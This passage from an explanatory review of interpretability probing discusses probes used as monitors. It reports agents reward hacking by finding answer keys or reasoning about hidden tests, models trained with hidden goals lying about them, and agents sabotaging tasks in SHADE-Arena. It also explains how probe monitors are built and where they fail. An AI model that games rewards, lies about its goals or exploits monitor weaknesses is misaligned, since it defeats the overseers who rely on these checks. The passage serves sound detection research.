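The team also combined a probe with a language model. The combined system relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low, and passes uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8 percent of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The team reports that a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google DeepMind drew on these findings when it added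 probes to the public version of Gemini.

### Reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect reward hacking, a behavior that arises in ordinary training. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently.

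Goodfire used simple, artificial examples of code to find a direction associated with reward hacking. It averaged the activations for two contrasting groups of examples and subtracted one average from the other, much as Anthropic had done with its two texts. Goodfire reports that the resulting probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch some reward hacking that language models miss when they read an agent's written reasoning. It also argues that having a language model judge every run is too slow and expensive. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these conclusions.

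For evidence that the direction represents a real concept and not an accidental correlation, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activate it most. One is about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. Another is about a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither resembles the artificial code, so the direction must respond to something more general than the style of the training examples. But the strongest examples don't show what a middling score means, and a threshold often falls among middling scores.

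Precision is also a poor test here because reward hacking is so common. A monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time. To predict how well a probe would work where reward hacking is rare, we need to know its false-positive rate on honest runs.

### Does a detector show what a model "knows"?

One objection to Goodfire's title is that a probe can distinguish cheating from honest work without the model knowing that it is cheating, in any sense beyond having activations that differ between the two. The probes in *AgentDecept*, for example, detected false reports written by Google's Gemini models, but they read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. Their success can't be evidence of what Gemini knew, because they had no access to Gemini's activations.

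Gao makes a related point with an argument like the data-processing inequality. The network computes an activation A from its input O, so for any outcome Y,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

because anyone with the input and the network's weights could compute the activation. A probe may still beat a text classifier, since the network has made the information easier to extract, but that advantage doesn't show that the probe has found a hidden intention.

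The simplest reply is that a detector can be useful without any claim about what the model knows. If it catches reward hacking with few false alarms, its user can stop the run whether or not the model "knew" anything. Goodfire itself puts the word in quotation marks in the body of its post, though not in the title.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reply by defining the word they need. They look for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that a model believes to be false, and count a model as believing something if at least one of these conditions holds:

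- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
- The model states it when researchers remove a pressure to say the opposite and change as little else as possible.
- The model has learned to predict a body of text that it could not predict well without treating the claim as true.

This definition makes no reference to intent or consciousness. Under it, a knowing falsehood can even be true, if the model's belief is mistaken.

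The team trained probes on 163,016 conversations, in which the false statements contradicted either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. They then tested the probes on a lie that no reader could recognise from the text. Two models trained to have different hidden goals both denied having the same goal, so one was lying and the other was honest. With the models' written reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, yet the best probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. A threshold chosen on data like the training set caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

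This is consistent with Gao's equation, because the two models differ in their weights, which someone who reads only the conversation doesn't have. The wording can't explain the probe's success. A general difference between the two models' activations might explain it, but the team also distinguished conversations about a model's real hidden goal from conversations about other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

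The same training data also produced useful detectors of sabotage in SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which researchers instruct some agents to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the team added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's score when the answer was "yes" with its score when the answer was "no". This method reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

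The probe that separated the denials is itself a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once. Someone studying how a network represents falsehood would find it hard to interpret, and would worry about how much of its answer the probe computes itself. For detection, its complexity matters only if it makes the probe slower or less reliable on new cases. But good detection shows only that the activations carry the information, which is the first of Harding's criteria for a representation. Barez and colleagues support using probes as detectors but advise against judging a model's safety from probe results.

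## Would the same accuracy appear in an untrained network?

Probes can score well even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has learned a property. The usual check is to train the same kind of probe on the activations of a network with the same architecture but random weights. Someone who only uses a probe as an alarm doesn't need this check, because how the information got into the activations doesn't matter for that use.

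### Why random layers preserve information

Random weights scramble the input but usually don't destroy it. Suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a random layer happens to compute

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂  
h₂ = x₁ + x₂

A linear probe can still recover x₁, as h₁ − h₂. More generally, if a layer multiplies its input x by a random square table of weights M, the table has an inverse with probability one. Any linear probe w on the input then has a counterpart wM⁻¹ on the output that gives the same scores, since

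(wM⁻¹)(Mx) = wx

Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, which often replaces negative numbers with zero. This loses some information, but a wide layer computes so many different mixtures that much of the input survives. In a transformer, the word embeddings stay in the running total, and random layers only add noise to them.

Trained layers can preserve less information about their inputs than random ones. Spiridonov and colleagues reconstructed the inputs of layers from their outputs. In 10 of 13 image classifiers, the reconstructions were worse on average for trained layers than for random layers, although in three of those 10 the difference was too small to interpret.

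### An early comparison

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares what recurrent networks learn about grammar when trained to predict the next word, translate English into German, predict a neighboring sentence, or reproduce their input. The text for every task came from the same collections, and an untrained network served as a comparison.

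Their multilayer probes predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. The baseline gave each word its most common label in the probe's training data. The table shows percent accuracy for the best recurrent layer of the untrained network and of the best trained network.

| Task | Share of probe training data | Baseline | Untrained | Best trained |
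|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the probe's training data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1 percent of the data, it was more than 20 points behind on both tasks and fell below the baseline.

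Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random recurrent network mixes neighboring words into each activation, and that a probe with plenty of data can memorize which combinations of words go with which label. They tested part of this explanation by training probes to identify a word from the activation a few positions away. These probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Memorizing neighboring words therefore can't explain why probes did better at grammar on trained networks, since the neighbors were harder to identify from those networks' activations.

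Some patterns across layers also appeared without training. In the untrained network, accuracy on parts of speech was higher in the first recurrent layer (93.7 percent) than in the second (90.5 percent), as in most of the trained networks. A researcher who saw only the trained networks might have concluded that they had learned to handle parts of speech in an early layer.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 small volumes of the scan for a response to the photographs. Sixteen passed a threshold that noise passes once in a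 thousand tests, so about eight false positives would be expected from that many tests. None passed after a correction for the number of tests.

Probing every layer of a network creates the same problem. Suppose a network has 24 layers and its activations contain no information about a property with two equally common labels. A researcher trains one probe per layer and tests each on 100 items. A probe that guesses at random gets 60 or more right about 2.8 percent of the time. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one probe did so would be

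1 − (1 − 0.0284)²⁴ ≈ 0.50

Half of all such experiments would find a layer that seems to encode the property. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.2 percent here. A probe would then need 65 correct answers, and the chance that at least one of the 24 probes would get that many by guessing is about 4 percent.

Real layers are correlated, because each builds on the one before and the researcher tests them all on the same items. The true chance of a false discovery is therefore below 50 percent, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. Bennett and colleagues make the same point about neighboring parts of a brain scan in the later journal version of their study. A better solution is for the researcher to shuffle the labels, retrain the probes on every layer, record the best score, and repeat this many times.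 The researcher then compares the real best score with the shuffled ones, which already account for the correlations between layers.

Choosing the best layer by its test score also inflates that score when the information is present. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data raised the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an earlier layer appeared to beat the last one when chosen on test data but did worse when chosen on validation data.

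### A random BERT reads film reviews

*The Dead Salmons* includes a similar demonstration on a BERT with random weights. The task was to tell positive sentences from negative ones in a set of 300 from film reviews. Many of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with sentiment at the 5 percent level without correction, and a simple probe scored better than chance.

The two results need different explanations. The paper expects a correction for multiple tests to remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's success may well be real, because a random BERT passes on information about its input, and words like "awful" reveal a review's sentiment. The mistake would be to conclude that this network had learned to analyse sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, all of which can affect probes:

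- The estimate is unreliable, for example because it changes with the random seed or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when a researcher uses a linear probe for an exclusive-or.
- Several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, which can also happen with interventions.
- The measurement doesn't match the claim, as when a researcher measures whether a property is decodable and concludes that the network computes it.

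A comparison with random networks mainly addresses the last of these. The paper turns it into a statistical test. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on B random networks and counts how many of them, k, score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The p-value is below 0.05 only if at most four of 100 random networks, or none of 20, match the trained network's probing accuracy.

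The test changed the conclusions of three probing experiments, each with 100 random networks. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

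The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. This time the random networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about geography, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

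### Which comparison to use

Different baselines answer different questions, and a probe can pass one and fail another.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does training make the property easier to decode? |
| Trained embeddings, random later layers | Do the trained later layers help, beyond what the embeddings provide? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe score this high by chance? |
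| Input embeddings alone | Is the property decodable before the first layer? |
| An early training checkpoint | Has the property become easier to decode since that point? |

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) shows why a shuffled-label control isn't enough. The researchers probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules, for eleven chemical properties. The probes did no better than chance on shuffled labels, so chance couldn't explain their high scores on the real ones. But probes on an untrained network scored within 0.036 of those on the trained one for every property. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. The probes were mostly recovering information already in the network's input.

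Input embeddings alone can also be too weak a baseline. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained network, supertag accuracy rose from 71.6 percent at the embeddings to 85.4 percent at the first recurrent layer, because even random weights add information about a word's context. Someone who compared a trained layer only with its embeddings would attribute this improvement to training.

Partly random networks can help identify what training changed. Spiridonov's team copied one trait of the trained weights at a time into random layers. Copying how often each output was active made the input harder to reconstruct in all 13 networks, while copying the directions the trained weights respond to made it easier in 11. In ResNet-50, effects like these nearly cancelled out, so comparing only with fully random layers would have made it look as though training had changed almost nothing.

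Probing checkpoints from training shows when a property becomes decodable. Jeon and colleagues probed one of their own networks throughout training and subtracted a random network's score each time. The trained network's advantage peaked after 5,000 training steps on one task, 15,000 on another and 25,000 on a third. By 40,000 steps it had fallen on three of the four tasks they checked. A classifier that uses only the text can also serve as a baseline at each checkpoint. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) required probes on one set of moral distinctions to beat a classifier based on word counts by at least 10 points.

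A single random network may be a poor baseline, because random networks' scores vary. In the brain-recording study, the scores of two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and once by 0.115. Half of the six models did no better than their random versions at classifying sleep stages, and half did no better at classifying emotions. Other methods and models show a clearer effect of training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual numbers of an activation. Its scores on three language models were 0.76 to 0.84 after training and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance.

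### What beating a random network shows

If a probe scores reliably higher on a trained network than on random ones, training has made the property easier for that kind of probe to extract with that amount of data. The size of the advantage depends on the probe and the data. For parts of speech, it ranges from 3 to 20 points. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that even a random transformer preserves the information in its input, so a strong enough probe with unlimited data could in principle do as well on a random network as on a trained one.

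Higher probing accuracy in a trained network than in an untrained one doesn't show that the trained network represents the probed property itself rather than something correlated with it, or that it uses the information. Ravichander's team found that pretrained word embeddings gave their networks this advantage on tense even when tense was useless for the task.

A trained network may use information even if a probe decodes it no more accurately than from an untrained version. The trained SynFlowNet designs good molecules, which the untrained one can't do. Molecular weight was just as easy to decode without training, but the trained network could have learned to use it when choosing what to add to a molecule. A S and colleagues conclude only that their probes couldn't detect what training had accomplished.

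### How much data a comparison needs

The gap between a trained and a random network also has to be large enough to rule out chance, and small gaps take a lot of data to confirm. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to estimate how much. The researcher runs a small pilot study and records the accuracies R₁ and R₂ of the two setups. The training set should then be large enough to bring each probe within ε = |R₁ − R₂|/2 of the best accuracy its kind can reach, so that the ranking can't reverse. Their formula is

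n = 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / ε²

where n is the number of training examples, |F| is the number of possible probes and δ is the accepted risk of error. Halving the difference between the setups quadruples the data required. For activations of 768 numbers, a difference of 13 points calls for about 22,000 examples, and one of 3.4 points for about 325,000.

These figures are not a guarantee, because the calculation miscounts the possible probes. A linear probe with 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, can take (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ forms, not 2³² × 769. With the correct count, the recommendations would be more than 350 times larger.

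Their simulations are a better guide. They repeatedly drew samples of test items and counted how often a difference was statistically significant. This share estimates the experiment's power, and a common target is 80 percent. With 16,384 training items, 1,024 test items were too few to tell BERT from averaged word embeddings on verb tense, but 4,096 were enough. Only 256 test items were needed to tell BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text.

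More data doesn't always show whether two probes differ. A linear probe and a small multilayer probe scored within about one point of each other at detecting swapped words, and a test with 16,384 items couldn't reliably distinguish them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that there was no real difference, although a very small one would have given the same result.

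## Does the probe track the named property or something correlated with it?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise harmful requests, using data in which every harmful request is short and every harmless one is long. A probe that detects only length will get every training example right, and every test example too if the test set is a random split of the same data. Statisticians call length a confounder in this case, because it accompanies the property of interest and could explain the result by itself.

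Most of the checks described so far would not reveal that a probe is detecting length instead of harm. A length detector does no better than chance on shuffled labels, so it passes that control. It needs little capacity to memorise, so its selectivity can be high, and it learns from few examples, so its description length is short. A test set in which length and harm vary separately would reveal the problem. If the set had equal numbers of short harmful, long harmful, short harmless and long harmless requests, the length detector would score 50 percent.

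### A harm detector that failed on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found signs of confounding in probes for harmful requests. They probed the last token's activation at the final layer of seven language models, using a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three other collections. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent.

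| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same collections | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

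Each new collection contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so the Gemma-3-4b probe's 29.5 percent accuracy on HarmBench means it missed 70.5 percent of the harmful requests. It also flagged 15.4 percent of Dolly's harmless ones. On an equal mix of the two collections it would score 57 percent, a little better than guessing. The Gemma-3-27b probe would do worse than guessing, since it flagged 10 percent of Dolly and none of HarmBench. Some of the probes might have worked better with a different threshold, but accuracy at a single threshold can't show how many.

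The training data suggests one explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had only learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on the training collections and classify nearly all of AdvBench as harmless. Wang's team didn't test this shortcut, but they ran three experiments on the role of wording.

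In one experiment, they replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in harmful and harmless prompts. It scored 84 to 100 percent, and usually above 95, on test prompts from the same collections it was fitted to. Since word counts were enough for a high score, the probes' high scores are weak evidence that they used anything else, although they could have. The team didn't test the classifier on the new collections, so we don't know whether the probes generalised any better than it would have.

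In another experiment, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded these harmless prompts. The table gives the percent accuracy on AdvBench of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. In the last two columns, the right answer is always "harmless".

| Model | Original | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, reworded |
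|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three quarters or more of the harmless prompts that kept the original structure, but far fewer after rewording. Some replacements were strange, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", because GPT-4o had instructions to choose words that sounded like the originals. Strange wording alone can't easily explain why the errors went so consistently in one direction, although it might confuse a probe. The probes also reacted to single words, flagging 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

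### Is the network or the training data at fault?

Wang and colleagues argue that if activations encoded a stable notion of harm, the probes' accuracy shouldn't fall so sharply on new data. This doesn't follow, because a probe can overlook a property that the activations represent perfectly well. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for the style of a prompt and one for its harmfulness. In the training data, harmful prompts have the activation (3, 1) and harmless ones (−3, −1). The boundary with the widest gap uses the score

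3 × style + 1 × harm

which depends mainly on style, because the two groups differ more in style. Now take a harmful prompt written in the harmless style, with the activation (−3, 1). Its score is −9 + 1 = −8, so the probe classifies it as harmless. A probe that ignored style and used only the second number would have been right about this prompt and about every training example. Nothing in the training data favoured it.

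The collapse therefore shows what those probes had learned from those collections, but not whether another probe, trained on the same activations with better data, would succeed. Wang's team got similar failures when they varied the layer and the type of classifier, including a small multilayer probe. They conclude that the problem is inherent to probing, but all of these probes learned from data with the same confounders. More varied training data can fix a failure on new kinds of prompt, as Google DeepMind's attention probe for Gemini showed, and Goodfire's reward-hacking probes reportedly work on inputs very unlike their training examples.

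The networks also seem able to recognise harm. When Wang's team asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the answers were correct 96.5 to 100 percent of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. But a model might compute whether a prompt is harmful only when asked, so these answers don't prove that the activations in the probing experiment contained that information.

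### Neighbouring words as a shortcut to grammar

Better data can separate harm from sentence structure, but some confounders are much harder to remove. For example, a word's neighbours are strong clues to its grammatical role. If an activation encodes that the previous word is "the", a probe can predict that the current word is a noun even if the network has not learned any grammar.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much a token's activation reveals about neighbouring words. They trained a probe to identify the word one, two or three places away from a single token's activation, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. With BERT, the best layers gave 62 percent accuracy for the next word and 51 percent for the previous one. Accuracy was 24 percent for words two places away and 15 percent for words three places away. At the embedding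 layer, before any information has mixed between tokens, accuracy was only 6 to 12 percent.

Their context-only hypothesis is that a probe relies only on the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found grammar in the activations should first rule this out, and that comparisons with the usual baselines can't do so. Random word tags and word embeddings contain no information about the neighbours, so a probe can beat both by using the neighbours. An untrained network does mix in information about the neighbours, but perhaps in a form that is harder for a probe to use than a trained network's.

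A popular finding is that early layers handle parts of speech and middle layers handle sentence structure. This could simply be because parts of speech depend mostly on close neighbours and sentence structure on more distant words. In BERT, adjacent words were easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, and words two or three places away were easiest to recover from layers 5 and 6.

Restricting the probe didn't settle this question. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to label grammatical relations from BERT's activations, the embedding layer did better than layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples and worse with more. If the middle layers represented grammar explicitly, one would expect their advantage over the embeddings to be clearest with few examples. With ELMo, they improved the word embeddings' results in small samples just by joining each embedding to a copy of itself, which adds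 no information. Comparisons based on small samples can therefore depend on the length of the activation.

The experiments show that probes could use neighbouring words, but don't show whether they do. Zhang and Bowman's comparison with an untrained network is some evidence against the strict hypothesis, since knowing the neighbours couldn't explain the trained networks' advantage at grammar. Training may still add something short of grammar, such as a summary of what kinds of words are nearby.

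### Looking for truth without labels

Probes for truth face an additional confounder. Their labels come from people, so a probe might learn to predict what people believe, which differs from the truth wherever people are wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels.

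CCS starts from yes-or-no questions and writes out each with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher saves an activation for each version. From every "Yes" activation the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

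[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second part discourages always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, so the researchers reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

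Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. Let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and let a probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is

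[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

which is the lowest loss possible. A linear probe may not be able to compute every such feature, so the proof doesn't predict which one CCS will find in practice.

To find out, Farquhar's team added distractions to film reviews and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included what a character called Alice thought of the review, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion. The team points out that CCS may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't prove that the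 model represents her beliefs.

A probe trained with correct labels still worked well in these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but without labels nothing directed CCS toward it. Taking the direction in which the paired activations differ most gave predictions similar to those of CCS, which suggests that CCS tends to find whatever is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

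The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had made a related criticism in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

### Do truth probes work on new kinds of statement?

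Training a probe on labels removes the ambiguity of CCS, but the probe can still track a confounder. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes trained on plain statements failed on their negations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one.

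We would expect this reversal from a probe that detects whether the things mentioned belong together. It would give a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and so get the second one wrong. In the middle layers, the probes trained on plain facts also worked on negated ones. The activations there may represent the truth of the whole statement, or at least something closer to it. Accuracy on plain facts alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer the middle layers to layer 4.

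Transfer between topics and kinds of falsehood is also uneven. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Transfer to sycophantic lies was considerably better in base models, which haven't yet been trained as chatbots. A probe trained on all the types at once did well on every dataset, so one direction can work for all of them even though training on a single type doesn't find it. However, the probe's success on these types is weaker evidence about how it would do on types left out of its training data.

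Changing the prompt's format can also affect a probe's accuracy. On questions that exploit common misconceptions, Farquhar's team found that CCS and similar methods became more accurate when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally. This instruction shouldn't have made much difference if the methods had found what the model knows. Even a probe that passes all of these tests may read features that have little influence on what the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only a weak overlap between the features that a truth probe weights most and those that affect a model's True/False answer.

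### Matched data and new data

The most direct remedy is to build data in which the confounder doesn't predict the label. For a harm probe, this means adding harmless prompts with the same length, structure and vocabulary as the harmful ones. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) sets a strict standard for such matching. His probes are meant to detect contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on questions from a test later used to measure its ability. He requires that nobody could tell from the text alone which questions the model was trained on. The surest way to meet this standard is to split one pool of questions at random and train a model on only half of them.

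This standard suits contamination because a question's text doesn't reveal whether a model has seen it. But harmfulness and truth depend on what the text means, so a good enough reader can always separate the two groups. A researcher can match the groups on features that seem irrelevant, but must decide which features those are and may miss one. Vocabulary is a difficult case because a word like "bomb" is both a shortcut for the probe and a legitimate sign of danger.

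Testing on data from another source helps to catch confounders that nobody listed in advance. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on scenarios about duty, consequences, virtue, justice and common-sense morality. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions before and after correlated only weakly. They concluded that the probes relied partly on the benchmark's wording. But a new dataset can only expose shortcuts that stop working on it. If both datasets pair harm with questions, a probe that detects questions will seem to detect harm in both. A more demanding test leaves no useful cue in the text, as when Hollinsworth's team compared two models that gave the same denial, one honestly and one falsely.

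### Subtracting what the surface explains

When matching isn't possible, a researcher can measure how well surface features of the text predict the label. Braun trains a second classifier on features that need no access to the model under study, such as character sequences, text length, punctuation and the text's predictability under another model. On WikiMIA, a common test for whether a model has seen a text in training, such a classifier was about 86 percent accurate. WikiMIA's two groups of texts come from different periods, so they differ in topic and style, and a probe's success on it is therefore poor evidence of memorization. On two better-matched sets, the surface classifier scored 49 to 52 percent, about chance.

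The obvious next step is to subtract the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's and credit the network with the rest. Braun simulated data with no contamination and found that this doesn't work:

| Number of surface features | Accuracy of surface classifier | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

Adding features without adding examples made the surface classifier harder to fit and less accurate, so the probe's lead over it grew even though there was nothing for the probe to find. The size of the lead depended on how the researcher had built this baseline.

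Braun's alternative looks at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If B is the surface classifier's accuracy, A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, and the weights w_ℓ add up to zero, then

Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − B) = Σ w_ℓ A_ℓ

so the baseline cancels out. But surface differences can also be easier to decode at some layers than at others, by up to 29 points in his tests. He corrected for this by splitting texts the model had not seen into two groups that differ on the surface, and measuring how well probes separated them at each layer. On real models, the correction varied more than the random variation the test was designed to allow for. Including that uncertainty raised his one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and he reports no evidence of contamination in any of the well-matched tests. The surface classifier remains useful as a warning. If it scores far above chance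 on groups that should look alike, the data can't support a conclusion about the network.

### Predicting the activations instead

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing. Their encoding probe predicts the activation from several known features of the input together, such as a word's meaning and its part of speech. They measure the share of the variation in the activations that the probe leaves unexplained, or 1 − R². They then remove one feature, refit the probe, and take the rise in unexplained variation as that feature's contribution.

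In an invented example, an encoding probe predicts a model's representations from a set of features and leaves 40 percent of the variation unexplained. That share rises to 55 percent without word identity, 42 percent without part of speech, and 70 percent without either. Word identity therefore explains 15 points that no other feature can, and part of speech explains 2. Removing both adds 30 points, so the remaining 13 are variation that either feature can explain. An ordinary probe for part of speech could score very well here, mostly by using word identity. Conditional probing also controls for a known feature, but the encoding probe measures several features on one scale.

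The two kinds of probe can give quite different results. In wav2vec2, a network that processes speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. Yet speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did. After Shen and colleagues trained the network further to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from the last layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations there.

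They also used the method to test whether syntax is decodable only because it correlates with vocabulary. In BERT and in the speech networks, removing the syntactic features increased the unexplained variation with word embeddings still in the probe, so vocabulary couldn't fully explain the result. But the syntactic features included a word's position and the length of the sentence, which a network could track without representing grammar. The probe also had no information about neighbouring words, so the result doesn't rule out the context-only hypothesis.

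A feature's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers the researcher uses to represent it. When Shen's team compressed the word embeddings from 100 numbers to 25, as many as they used for acoustics, the measured contribution of vocabulary fell to about 57 percent of its original size. They therefore trusted comparisons of the same feature across networks more than rankings of different features within one network. A feature with a small contribution can still be important, because later layers may depend heavily on a property that accounts for very little of the variation.

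## Does the network act on the direction a probe finds?

A researcher can test a linear probe by moving activations along the direction of its weights and watching the output. If the network uses the same direction for the property, the output should change as though the property had changed. Giulianelli's team got this result for verb agreement. The clearest positive result comes from a network trained on a board game, because the rules determine exactly how the output should change.

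### Othello-GPT

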